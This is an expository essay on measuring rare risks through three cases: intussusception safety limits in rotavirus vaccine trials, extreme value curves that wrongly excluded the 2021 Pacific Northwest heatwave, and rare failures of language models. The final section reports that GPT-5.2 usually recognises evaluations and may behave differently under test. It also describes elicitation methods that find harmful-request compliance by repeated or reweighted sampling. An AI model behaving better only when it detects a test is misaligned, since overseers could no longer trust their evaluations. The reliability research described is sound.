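Merck was already testing its own vaccine, RotaTeq, when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. Heyse and colleagues describe the trial that Merck then designed. Merck randomly assigned infants to three doses of RotaTeq or a placebo, starting at 6 to 12 weeks of age, and counted cases of intussusception in the 42 days after each dose. It assumed a natural rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year, or about 1.4 per 10,000 over the 102 days it expected the three windows to cover. About eight of 60,000 infants would therefore develop intussusception even if the vaccine was harmless, so Merck needed a control group to tell whether the vaccine had added any cases.

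The two groups were equal in size, so if the vaccine was harmless, each case was equally likely to occur in either. An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to and could recommend stopping the trial once the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk (the rate in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group) lay entirely above 1. Six vaccine cases and no placebo cases would have been enough, because with a harmless vaccine, six cases would all occur in the vaccine group only once in 64 times. The board applied a separate limit to cases within seven days of a dose, when most of the RotaShield cases had occurred.

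To succeed, the trial also had to end with the upper limit of the interval at 10 or below. If 60,000 infants weren't enough, Merck would add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000. In Merck's simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, and a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk caused the trial to stop 85% to 91% of the time. The real trial needed one additional group of 10,000 infants.

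Merck also made sure that a case would be found and reported. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A committee that didn't know who had received the vaccine judged each possible case.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested its vaccine, Rotarix, in 11 Latin American countries and Finland. Kou (2008), in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, reviewed the trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GSK originally planned to exclude an excess of more than 2 cases per 10,000 infants, assuming that 0.3 per 10,000 would fall ill naturally during the observation period. By May 2004 it had seen 14 cases, a rate of 2 to 4 per 10,000. With so many cases, natural variation made the confidence interval too wide for even a harmless vaccine to meet the limit, so GSK raised the limit to 6 per 10,000.

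A limit on harm should be based on how much harm is acceptable, but GSK chose the new limit partly because the trial could meet it. Kou accepted the change because the independent monitoring committee had approved it, although the FDA had not agreed to it during the trial. GSK also did not know how the cases were divided between the groups when it made the change.

| | RotaTeq | Rotarix |
|---|---|---|
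| Infants given vaccine | 34,837 | 31,673 |
| Infants given placebo | 34,788 | 31,552 |
| Observation window | 42 days after each of three doses | 31 days after each of two doses |
| Cases, vaccine and placebo | 6 and 5 | 7 and 7 |
| Highest acceptable upper limit | Relative risk of 10 | 6 extra cases per 10,000 |
| Upper 95% limit found | Relative risk of 6.4 | 2.6 extra cases per 10,000 |

The Rotarix counts are based on the day symptoms began. GSK used the day of diagnosis and counted six vaccine cases and seven placebo cases. Its vaccine count excludes one infant diagnosed a day after the window closed.

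Both companies named intussusception as a possible harm before they saw any results. This matters because when a trial records hundreds of kinds of illness, a few will differ between the groups by chance. Cortese and Parashar's *Prevention of Rotavirus Gastroenteritis Among Infants and Children* reports two differences in illnesses the companies had not named. In the final-stage trials of RotaTeq, five vaccinated infants and one placebo infant developed Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. In the Rotarix trial, convulsions were significantly more common after the vaccine, with 16 cases against 6, but the difference was no longer significant once analysts combined all the diagnostic terms for convulsions. Differences like these are a reason for another study, and by 2008 surveillance had found no sign that RotaTeq raised the risk of Kawasaki disease.

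### What the trials excluded

Later reviews, such as *Childhood Intussusception*, say that the two trials excluded a risk like RotaShield's, which was about one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 infants. The trials' main confidence limits don't support this, because both allow a larger risk. In the RotaTeq trial, the upper limit was a relative risk of 6.4, which would mean nearly 8 extra cases per 10,000, given the placebo group's rate of 1.4 per 10,000. In the Rotarix trial, the upper limit was 2.6 extra cases per 10,000.

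RotaShield's excess cases of intussusception were concentrated in days 3 to 14 after the first dose. Cortese and Parashar report that no infant in either group of the RotaTeq trial developed the condition in days 1 to 21 after the first dose, and none in the Rotarix trial did in days 0 to 14. The rule of three therefore gives upper limits on the risk in those periods of 1 in 11,600 for RotaTeq and 1 in 10,600 for Rotarix, so each trial just excluded a risk of 1 in 10,000. Calculating these limits doesn't require a control group, because they apply to all cases, whether natural or caused by the vaccine.

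The short period makes it much easier to distinguish cases caused by the vaccine from natural ones. Over the full 102 days Merck expected about five natural cases in its vaccine group, but over a single week it would expect only one case in every three such trials. Looking only at a short period could miss harm, since a new vaccine might cause it later than the old one did. This was one reason Merck also followed infants for 42 days.

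The exclusion also applies only to infants like those in the trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Rotarix EPAR scientific discussion* reports that most RotaShield cases were in infants who had their first dose at four months or older. No infant in Merck's trial had a first dose that late. A World Health Organization committee later found too little evidence that RotaShield was safer in infants under 60 days old, but it advised taking a possible effect of age into account when assessing rotavirus vaccines. If age does matter, a clean result in two-month-olds doesn't rule out the harm in a country where many infants get their first dose late.

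### The smaller risk that appeared later

Regulators asked for more studies after approval. Merck followed about 44,000 infants in one, and a second was to cover about 90,000 in a network of health providers that works with CDC. For Rotarix, Henchal (2008) reports in *Product Approval Information* that the FDA required a study large enough to detect a relative risk of 2.5, which would probably need at least 44,000 subjects.

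The early results were reassuring. By May 2008 the CDC network had recorded about 77,000 first doses of RotaTeq, with no cases of intussusception in the following week. Cortese and Parashar concluded from this and the trial that any risk in the week after the first dose was no greater than 1 in 25,000 to 50,000. VAERS had received relatively many reports of cases in that week, but nobody could tell whether they reflected a small risk or better reporting.

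Studies in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil found a small risk from the two vaccines, about 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. MDedge's *New rotavirus vaccine raises intussusception risk* gives estimates for Rotarix of 1 in 51,000 in Mexico and 1 in 68,000 in Brazil. The risk does not always follow the first dose. In Brazil it appeared in the week after the second, according to *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination*. Studies in sub-Saharan Africa found no increase.

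These findings are consistent with the trials. At a risk of 1 in 51,000, the 31,673 infants who received Rotarix would have had 0.6 extra cases on average, with a 54% chance of no extra cases. The trial's upper limit of 2.6 per 10,000 is 13 times the Mexican estimate. The trials had excluded only larger risks, so "no increased risk" did not mean that the vaccine never causes intussusception.

No practical trial could have excluded the smaller one. Let b be the natural rate during the observation window and d the excess to exclude. With n infants in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about √(2b/n). For a harmless vaccine to have an 80% chance of an upper 95% limit below d, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

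n = 2.8² × 2b/d²

The table uses Merck's planning figure of 1.4 natural cases per 10,000 for b.

| Excess to exclude | Vaccinated infants needed if no case occurs | Infants needed in each group with natural cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 55,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 5.5 million |

Halving the excess to be excluded doubles the number of infants needed if the event never occurs naturally, and quadruples it if it does. A trial that counted only events in the first week after one dose could exclude an excess of 1 in 50,000 with roughly 400,000 infants per group, but it would have missed the Brazilian pattern if that dose had been the first.

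Surveillance can reach such numbers because it observes infants who are being vaccinated anyway. Merck had distributed about 14 million doses of RotaTeq in the United States by March 2008, enough for more than 4 million infants at three doses each. An excess of 1 in 100,000 would produce more than 40 extra cases among them. However, surveillance gives a weaker comparison than a trial because it has no assigned control group, and the first infants harmed are ordinary patients rather than trial participants.

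### Whether the delay was worth it

Large trials take time, and rotavirus was killing about half a million young children a year. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that eight more years of research passed between RotaShield's withdrawal and the licensing of new vaccines. Merck's trial, which began in 2001 and lasted four years, accounts for only part of this delay, but an earlier vaccine would have saved some of the children who died in those years.

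How much harm a trial must exclude depends on what the vaccine prevents. In *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999), CDC warned for this reason that its decision might not suit countries with far more rotavirus disease. With about 130 million births a year worldwide, half a million annual rotavirus deaths is about 38 per 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented only half of them would save 19. RotaShield's original trials had already ruled out more than about 10.5 cases of intussusception per 10,000, so the vaccine would have prevented more deaths than it caused even if every case had been fatal. For a country with average rotavirus mortality, trials with 10,000 vaccinated infants were large enough.

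In the United States rotavirus killed only about 1 child in 200,000, so a vaccine's main benefit was keeping children out of hospital. About 140 of every 10,000 children went into hospital with rotavirus, and RotaShield prevented almost all such stays in its trials. One case of intussusception per 10,000 is far fewer, but eight of the first 15 reported cases needed surgery to free the bowel, and the vaccine went to healthy infants, most of whom would never have become seriously ill with rotavirus. With few deaths to prevent, American regulators could reasonably insist on a much lower limit on this risk than a poorer country needed.

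Such comparisons can go wrong if they treat an upper limit as the expected harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used to make decisions, and recommend using the whole range of plausible rates, weighted by everything known beforehand. RotaTeq's limit of 1 in 11,600 equals 86 cases of intussusception per million infants, whereas surveillance later suggested 10 to 60. A regulator who used the figure of 86 could reject a vaccine whose benefit slightly exceeds its harm.

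## The 2021 North American heatwave and estimating a tail from past extremes

Merck could look for a rare harm in tens of thousands of infants, but a town's temperature records grow by only one summer a year. By the rule of three, showing that a temperature occurs less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of records without it, and many places have only a few decades. Engineers still have to decide how much heat a power line must withstand, so they fit a curve to the extremes on record and extend it to rarer ones. The June 2021 heatwave in western North America far exceeded the limits that such curves implied.

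### Fitting a curve to each year's hottest day

A curve fitted to all daily temperatures mostly reflects ordinary days, so it can match the record closely and still be badly wrong about the hottest ones. Extreme value theory avoids this by leaving out the ordinary days. Its most common form fits a curve to only the highest temperature of each year, so 70 years of records become 70 numbers. Hydrologists do the same with heavy rain, and researchers have recently tried the theory on rare failures of language models.

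A theorem by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko narrows the choice of curve. As the blocks of time grow longer, the distribution of their maxima can settle into only three types, whatever the distribution of the daily values. A single formula, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, covers all three, as Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, explain. It gives the probability that a year's maximum is no higher than x:

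G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets where the yearly maxima are centred, and the scale σ sets how much they vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off as a power of x, like the Pareto tail of the speed-ups. If ξ is zero, it falls off exponentially. If ξ is negative, the expression in square brackets reaches zero at a finite temperature, and the curve gives no chance of anything hotter:

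upper limit = μ − σ/ξ

Temperatures usually give a negative shape. Patel and Schneider found one in every region of a 500-year climate simulation.

Climate scientists usually express rarity as a return period, 1/(1 − G(x)), which is the average number of years between maxima above x. A 100-year temperature has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year.

For an invented town with a location of 31 °C, a scale of 1.6 °C and a shape of −0.4, the upper limit is 31 + 1.6/0.4, or 35 °C. The table shows the effect of changing only the shape.

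| Shape | 10-year temperature | 100-year temperature | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 33.4 °C | 34.4 °C | 35.0 °C |
| −0.3 | 33.6 °C | 35.0 °C | 36.3 °C |
| −0.2 | 33.9 °C | 35.8 °C | 39.0 °C |
| −0.1 | 34.2 °C | 36.9 °C | 47.0 °C |

The 10-year temperature rises by less than a degree from the top of the table to the bottom. About seven years in a 70-year record should exceed it, so the town can check it against its data. The limit rises by 12 degrees, and the town has no data to check it against. A day of 37 °C is impossible at a shape of −0.3, but happens about once in 1,000 years at −0.2 and about once in 110 years at −0.1.

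The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because it describes what happens as blocks grow ever longer, whereas a year has only 365 days, few of them in high summer, and one hot day tends to follow another. Hall and Weissman (1997), in *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities*, point out that such a model is an approximation that should improve further out in the tail, but its exact accuracy is unknown. The theorem also assumes that every year's weather comes from the same population, so the mixture argument still applies, and a rare kind of weather that is missing from the record has no effect on the fit.

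A common variant uses every value above a high threshold instead of one value per year. It uses more of the data, but its shape parameter is the same and just as important. Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, studied this variant, including how well it estimates a distribution's upper limit.

### The estimated limit and the heatwave

On 29 June 2021 the village of Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. A wildfire destroyed the village the next day. The heat killed an estimated 619 people in the province.

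In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) needed to know how rare the heatwave was so that they could estimate how much climate change had contributed to it. They averaged daily maximum temperatures over a region around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and kept the highest average of each year since 1950. The data came from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. The 2021 value was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

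Because the region is warming, Philip and colleagues let the curve's location rise in proportion to the global mean temperature and kept its scale and shape constant. The curve fitted the years up to 2020 very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, and its upper limit in the climate of 2021 was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The heatwave exceeded that limit by 4.2 °C, more than three times the margin of error.

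A method designed for estimating tails had ruled out an event that then happened. Without a fitted curve, 71 years with no such heatwave would have supported only a rate below about once in 24 years, and even that assumes an unchanging climate. The stronger conclusion that such a heatwave could never happen came from the shape of the curve.

The same thing happened at many individual weather stations as in the regional average. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted curves to data up to 2020 from 438 stations in the US part of the region. When they treated each station separately and allowed for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperature exceeded the fitted limit at over 38% of stations, or about 170. One heatwave caused all of these failures, so they are not independent.

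Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. The first still left out the 2021 temperature but rejected any curve whose upper limit was below it. The shape parameter rose to about −0.2, the curve fitted the earlier years noticeably worse, and the return period was still at least 10,000 years. The second fit included 2021 as an ordinary data point and gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100. They said none of the three approaches was fully satisfying and used the 1,000-year figure. Their conclusion that the heatwave would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused climate change therefore relies on a curve fitted with the heatwave included.

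### Why the limit was too low

One explanation is that 71 years is too short a record. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023) tested this in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, using ensembles, which are sets of runs of one climate model from slightly different starting conditions. They pooled 84 runs of one model and 90 of another to establish the true 100-year temperature, then fitted the usual curve to 71 years of a single run, as if no other data existed. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics* (Zeder, 2023) reports that such fits generally put the 100-year temperature too low and that recent warming has made the error worse.

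The simulations also produced heatwaves that, like the one in 2021, had zero probability under a fit to the preceding years (*Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events* (2023)). The same model, with the same physics, generated both those years and the "impossible" heatwaves, so the fit's failure on real observations doesn't need an unusual cause.

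Patel and Schneider explain why the error is in this direction. If temperatures have an upper limit, a short record will probably contain nothing close to it, so the limit looks lower than it is. In the 500-year simulation, estimates of the 100-year temperature from short samples were as much as 1.5 °C too low. Most of the bias disappeared with 30 to 50 years of data, though, and Philip and colleagues had 71. Patel and Schneider simulated steady climates, while Zeder simulated warming ones, which may be why 71 years was still too short in Zeder's simulations.

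In the attribution study, Philip and colleagues also fitted the GEV curve to 21 sets of climate-model simulations, many of them much longer than the real record, and got shapes between −0.29 and −0.18. They had accepted only models whose shape was consistent with observations, but this allowed any value from −0.5 to 0. None of the models was near the −0.4 that produced the limit of 35.5 °C, so −0.4 was probably too low. The fit with a shape of −0.2 makes the heatwave possible, but still gives it a return period of 10,000 years or more.

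Another explanation is that several physical causes combined. Condensation over the Pacific had already warmed the air before it reached the region. Under a strong ridge of high pressure, this air sank, and compression heated it further. The sun also shone from clear skies near the longest day of the year, and winds off the land held back the cool sea air. Earlier heatwaves had similar causes, according to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), but in 2021 several were exceptionally strong, including record heat in the middle of the atmosphere.

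If such causes amplify one another, the hottest summers may follow a different curve from the rest. Philip and colleagues raised this possibility but assumed for their analysis that the heatwave was a rare event from the same population as other summers. Zhang and colleagues cite another team's evidence against that assumption. At many stations, the GEV curve fitted the data acceptably before 2021 was added and poorly afterward. I would give this little weight if the test was run only because 2021 was an outlier, since adding any outlier makes a fit worse.

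The pressure pattern was not exceptional. Philip and colleagues found that about 1% of June and July days since 1948 closely resembled it, which is normal for this kind of pattern. Dry soil, which can't cool the air by evaporation, seems to have had only a modest effect while the heat was building. Forecasters predicted the temperatures several days ahead, so known physics was enough to produce them. For someone relying on the earlier record, it makes little practical difference whether 2021 was a rare draw or a different kind of summer, because the record contained no example of either.

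The selection effect is a third explanation. Scientists studied this region because it had broken its record by so much, and an extraordinary year is always likely somewhere on Earth. Philip and colleagues estimated that the heatwave covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so the world has roughly 60 areas of that size. If each has such a heatwave once in 1,000 years, one should occur somewhere about every 15 years.

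This makes the event much less surprising, but only if the return period of 1,000 years per area is right. At 10,000 years per area, the world would see one such event about every 170 years. If the limit of 35.5 °C had been correct, the event would have had zero probability in every area, so the number of areas would not matter. Selection can explain why people were looking at a very rare event, but the error in the estimated shape has to explain why the event exceeded the estimated limit.

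### Extrapolating with the right curve

Errors would remain even if nature followed the chosen curve exactly. Van Nooijen and Kolechkina (2012) simulated this ideal case in *Estimates of Extremes in the Best of All Possible Worlds*. They fitted a GEV curve with its shape fixed at zero to data on the flow of the Nile, and treated the fitted curve as the truth. They then drew 1,000 artificial records from it for each of three lengths (20, 50 and 100 years), and used each record to estimate the flows that have a 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year.

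The estimates from short records varied considerably, although every fit used the correct type of curve and the correct shape. The true 1-in-1,000 flow was about 1,916 in the units of the data. The standard large-sample formula gives a standard error for its estimate of about 200 with 20 years of data and about 90 with 100 years. Van Nooijen and Kolechkina concluded that one probably can't estimate a 1-in-k event accurately enough with fewer than k observations.

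Their Nile results also depend heavily on whether they fix the shape. When they estimated it from the data, they got −0.198, which implies that the flow can never exceed about 1,652. With a shape of zero, the river would exceed that flow about once in 185 years, so a dam might well face it in its lifetime.

Patel and Schneider measured the error when the shape parameter is also estimated from the data, using daily rainfall from a simulation equivalent to nearly 13,000 years. They cut the simulation into shorter records and estimated the 1,000-year rainfall from each. The middle half of the estimates spanned 28.6 mm with 10-year records, 12.8 mm with 30-year records and 6.8 mm with 100-year records. Averaging the estimates from many 10-year records did not help much, because most of them erred in the same direction.

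### Attempts to repair the method

Zhang and colleagues pooled data from the stations, again using only data up to 2020. Neighbouring places have similar climates, so their model made the curve's parameters vary smoothly across the map, and data from the other stations informed each station's estimates. The model also allowed for one heatwave hitting many stations at once, and it included drought, urban growth and the state of the Pacific Ocean.

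| Model | Stations where 2021 exceeded the fitted limit |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, greenhouse gases only | over 38% |
| Each station alone, all influences | over 28% |
| Parameters pooled across the map | 10.3% |
| Pooled, and allowing for shared heatwaves | 3.4% |

Pooling helps, but Zhang and colleagues designed the model knowing what had happened in 2021, so this was not a forecast. Leaving out the urban growth measure also raises the last figure from 3.4% to 9.4%. A limit can pass the test by being too high to be useful, and at many coastal stations the pooled limits were finite but very large. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024) examines record-breaking heatwaves around the world and finds that many fall within the estimated limits, but only with spatial methods of this kind.

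Climate-model ensembles provide far more years than any weather station, but Patel and Schneider still recommend at least 30 to 50 years per run, depending on the place and the variable. More runs can't correct an error that the model makes in every run. In the attribution study, the models' 1,000-year temperatures for the same region ranged from 30 °C to 43 °C. Philip and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing events of equal rarity instead of equal temperature, which works for measuring the effect of warming but not for deciding whether 40 °C can happen.

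Physics can set a limit without a record of extremes. In 2023 Yi Zhang and William Boos derived one from convection. Once air near the ground is hot enough compared with the air several kilometres up, it rises and carries the heat away. Like the argument from the faces of a die, this one depends on how the results come about. *Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models* reports that, in a large ensemble, physical limits for the mid-latitudes were 3 to 8 °C higher than the fitted ones. An error of that size in the fitted limits would be about enough to account for the 2021 heatwave.

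But a physical limit assumes ideal conditions that may rarely occur, so it doesn't show how often temperatures come close to it. It also depends on how hot the air aloft can get, which must itself be estimated, and in 2021 that air was also at record temperatures. Nicolas and Hotz (2026) consider separate limits for dry and moist convection in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for extreme surface temperatures*. Leterrier (2025) lists carrying the physical limit's own uncertainty through to the fitted curve as work still to be done.

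### What a fitted tail needs before it can exclude an event

Some researchers still treat fitted limits as real ones. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of France, uses the formula μ − σ/ξ and states that the result "describes the maximal possible temperature". It reports uncertainty as the range of the middle half of its estimates. This typical range leaves out the highest quarter of the estimates, which are the ones that matter for a power grid.

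A claim that a temperature can't occur should hold for every shape that the data and physics leave plausible. Patel and Schneider suggest that someone who estimates a shape of −0.6 from 30 years of temperatures should consider values up to −0.3. For the Pacific Northwest, the 95% interval for the shape ran from −0.5 to 0 even with 2021 included, and at 0 there is no upper limit. In the invented town, if the shape could be anything from −0.4 to −0.1 and the location and scale are right, engineers can claim that 37 °C occurs at most about once in 110 years, but not that it never occurs.

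The claim should therefore be about how often an extreme occurs, and the frequency should not be far beyond what the historical record can support. Hard limits are also a problem in forecasting. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) points out that a record-breaking event may have had zero probability under a fitted generalized extreme value (GEV) curve, and a forecast that gives zero probability to something that happens gets the worst possible score. The paper develops an alternative curve without a hard limit.

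The method also has to work on data not used to design it. One could fit curves to the years before 1990 at stations worldwide, chosen without regard to their later records, and count how often later years exceed the fitted limits. Temperatures never exceed a true limit, so even a few cases from separate heatwaves would show that the method sets limits too low. Passing this test would not show whether the place in question can have a kind of weather missing from its record, which only knowledge of the atmosphere can answer.

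## Language models in use and failures too rare for a test set

A company testing a language model (a program that writes replies to text) can collect thousands of results in an afternoon, while a town gets only one new annual maximum a year. But users will then send the model far more queries than the company tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. If a model fails on none of 1,000 test queries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. At a billion queries a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean three million failures daily.

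A very high score can also leave many failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking model avoided violations in 99.9441% of the company's internal safety tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that the remaining 0.0559% would mean more than 500 failures per million queries.

### Test queries and users' queries

That figure applies to real use only if users send the same mix of queries as the test. Software engineers call this mix the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability distribution of a program's inputs in actual operation. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 tax questions and 1 in 10,000 other questions. If tax questions make up 1% of a test, the model fails on 0.02% of test questions. If they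 make up 10% of users' queries, it fails on 0.11% of those queries, more than five times as often. A larger test with the same 1% of tax questions would estimate the 0.02% rate more precisely, but the failure rate for users would still be 0.11%.

Safety tests can err in the other direction, because developers often fill them with prompts chosen to provoke failures. Models can also tell many tests from real use. In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real conversations. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018%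 of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, adding more queries of the same kind won't correct the result.

### Counting failures

Even with the right mix of queries, counting rare failures is expensive. If a model fails at rate p, the standard error of the rate measured in n runs is about √(p/n). Kim and colleagues work out the cost for a model with "five nines" of reliability, meaning that it succeeds 99.999% of the time and fails once in 100,000 runs. To measure that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, one needs:

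n = p/(standard error)² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10 million

The precision depends on the number of failures, not the number of runs. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, ten million runs produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes just 300,000 runs, but none of them can fail. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

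Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered programs such as aircraft flight controls, where the target may be less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

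Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid such a test by running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in ten billion runs. But confirming that the failures are independent, they argued, would take a test about as long.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), where they examined how much past runs without failure tell us about future ones. In a simple version of their argument, a tester who knows nothing about the failure rate treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n runs without a failure, the chance that the next n runs will also have none is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. To be confident of a much longer run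 without failures, the tester must have had good reasons to expect one before testing began.

Those prior reasons are hard to express as a single distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore use a set of prior distributions and report the range of answers. Their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover long conversations or agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools), where one result affects the next.

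Direct counting is more practical for language models than for flight controls, because a short query takes seconds and thousands can run at once. Ten million runs are expensive but possible. However, to show with 95% confidence that a model fails on average no more than once in a billion queries, a company needs three billion tests without a failure. Someone or something must also grade every answer. The result applies only to the version tested, and a new version may follow within weeks. OpenAI's samples of real conversations with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 begin 29 days apart.

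### Sampling where failures concentrate

A tester needs ten million runs only if they draw queries in proportion to how often they occur in use. Kim and colleagues found that they could often use fewer runs because failures cluster. They turned nine problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Each template yielded about 100,000 problems. They gave these problems to three fairly small models and took a majority vote over several answers to each one.

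In three examples, a single value in the template accounted for most of the failures.

| Model | Value that caused trouble | Share of failures | Share expected if failures were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water in a recipe | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b-low | The fraction 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A field of 35 units | 81% | 11% |

The models often repeated the same errors. The Qwen model converted the cup of water into teaspoons, although the problem didn't call for it, and gpt-oss repeatedly got 84 × 2/7 wrong.

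Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies to the majority votes. On one template, the Qwen model failed on 0.150% of problems with four votes and 0.061% with sixteen. If every attempt at every problem had the same small, independent chance of error, going from four votes to sixteen would have cut the failure rate to less than one in a billion. Adding votes removed random slips, but the model still failed on the problems that it usually gets wrong.

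Importance sampling uses this clustering. The tester draws more of the troublesome problems and, to compensate, weights each failure by the problem's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a model fails on 2 problems in 10,000, and 86% of the failures come from one of 15 equally common values. The tester would expect two failures in 10,000 ordinary draws, but about 13 if half of the draws used the troublesome value.

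A failure with that value has a weight of (1/15)/(1/2), or 0.13, and a failure with any other value has a weight of (14/15)/(1/2), or 1.87. The weighted count still averages two, so the estimated rate is unbiased, and it varies less from test to test. The 10,000 draws give about the same precision as 27,000 ordinary ones. The gain is modest because the few failures with other values each count 14 times as much as one with the troublesome value, and so cause most of the remaining uncertainty.

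The tester doesn't know in advance which values cause trouble. Kim and colleagues find them with the cross-entropy method. They start with ordinary draws, note which values appear in the failures, shift the sampling slightly towards those values, and repeat this ten times. They then mix some ordinary draws back in so that no problem's chance of selection falls too far below its original level.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with sixteen votes. With four votes on the same template, the saving was only 1.06-fold, because random errors were more common and did not cluster. The saving was no more than about 17-fold for any other combination of model and template, and there was almost none for a few.

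These savings may also be hard to obtain in practice. Kim and colleagues counted a saving only if about 99% of their 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate, which they knew from a very large number of draws from stored answers. Someone who needs importance sampling doesn't know the true rate, so they can't discard the settings that fail this check. If the early draws miss a second cluster of failures, the final interval may be narrow but exclude the true rate.

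The method separated models that an ordinary benchmark would rank as equal. On one template, with sixteen votes, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, so all three were more than 99.9% accurate. Per million problems, that is 254 failures for gpt-oss and 614 for Qwen. The lowest failure rate the method measured on any template was 17 in 100,000, which is still far from the 1 in 100,000 that five nines requires.

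Several combinations produced no failures, including Gemini on five of the nine templates. Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million for these cases, based on a million draws. But the draws came from stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh runs.

The templates also make the search unusually easy, because every problem has a few known parts that the tester can vary. Since ordinary queries have no such parts, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from an artificial distribution. They then estimate the probability of a severe behaviour in steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tester never has to measure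 anything rarer than 1 in 10. The method needs as few as 200 runs, but Eshra and colleagues warn that its probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

Even a single query can have a tail, because a model may answer it differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. They estimated the small probabilities of compliance by sampling from an altered model that complies more often and reweighting the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

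### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling produces failures, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast failures that have not yet occurred. A query that gets a good answer once may still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad one. They call the probability of a bad answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every query in a test, then estimate how high it will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

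The forecast uses extreme value theory, the method that climate scientists apply to annual maximum temperatures. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

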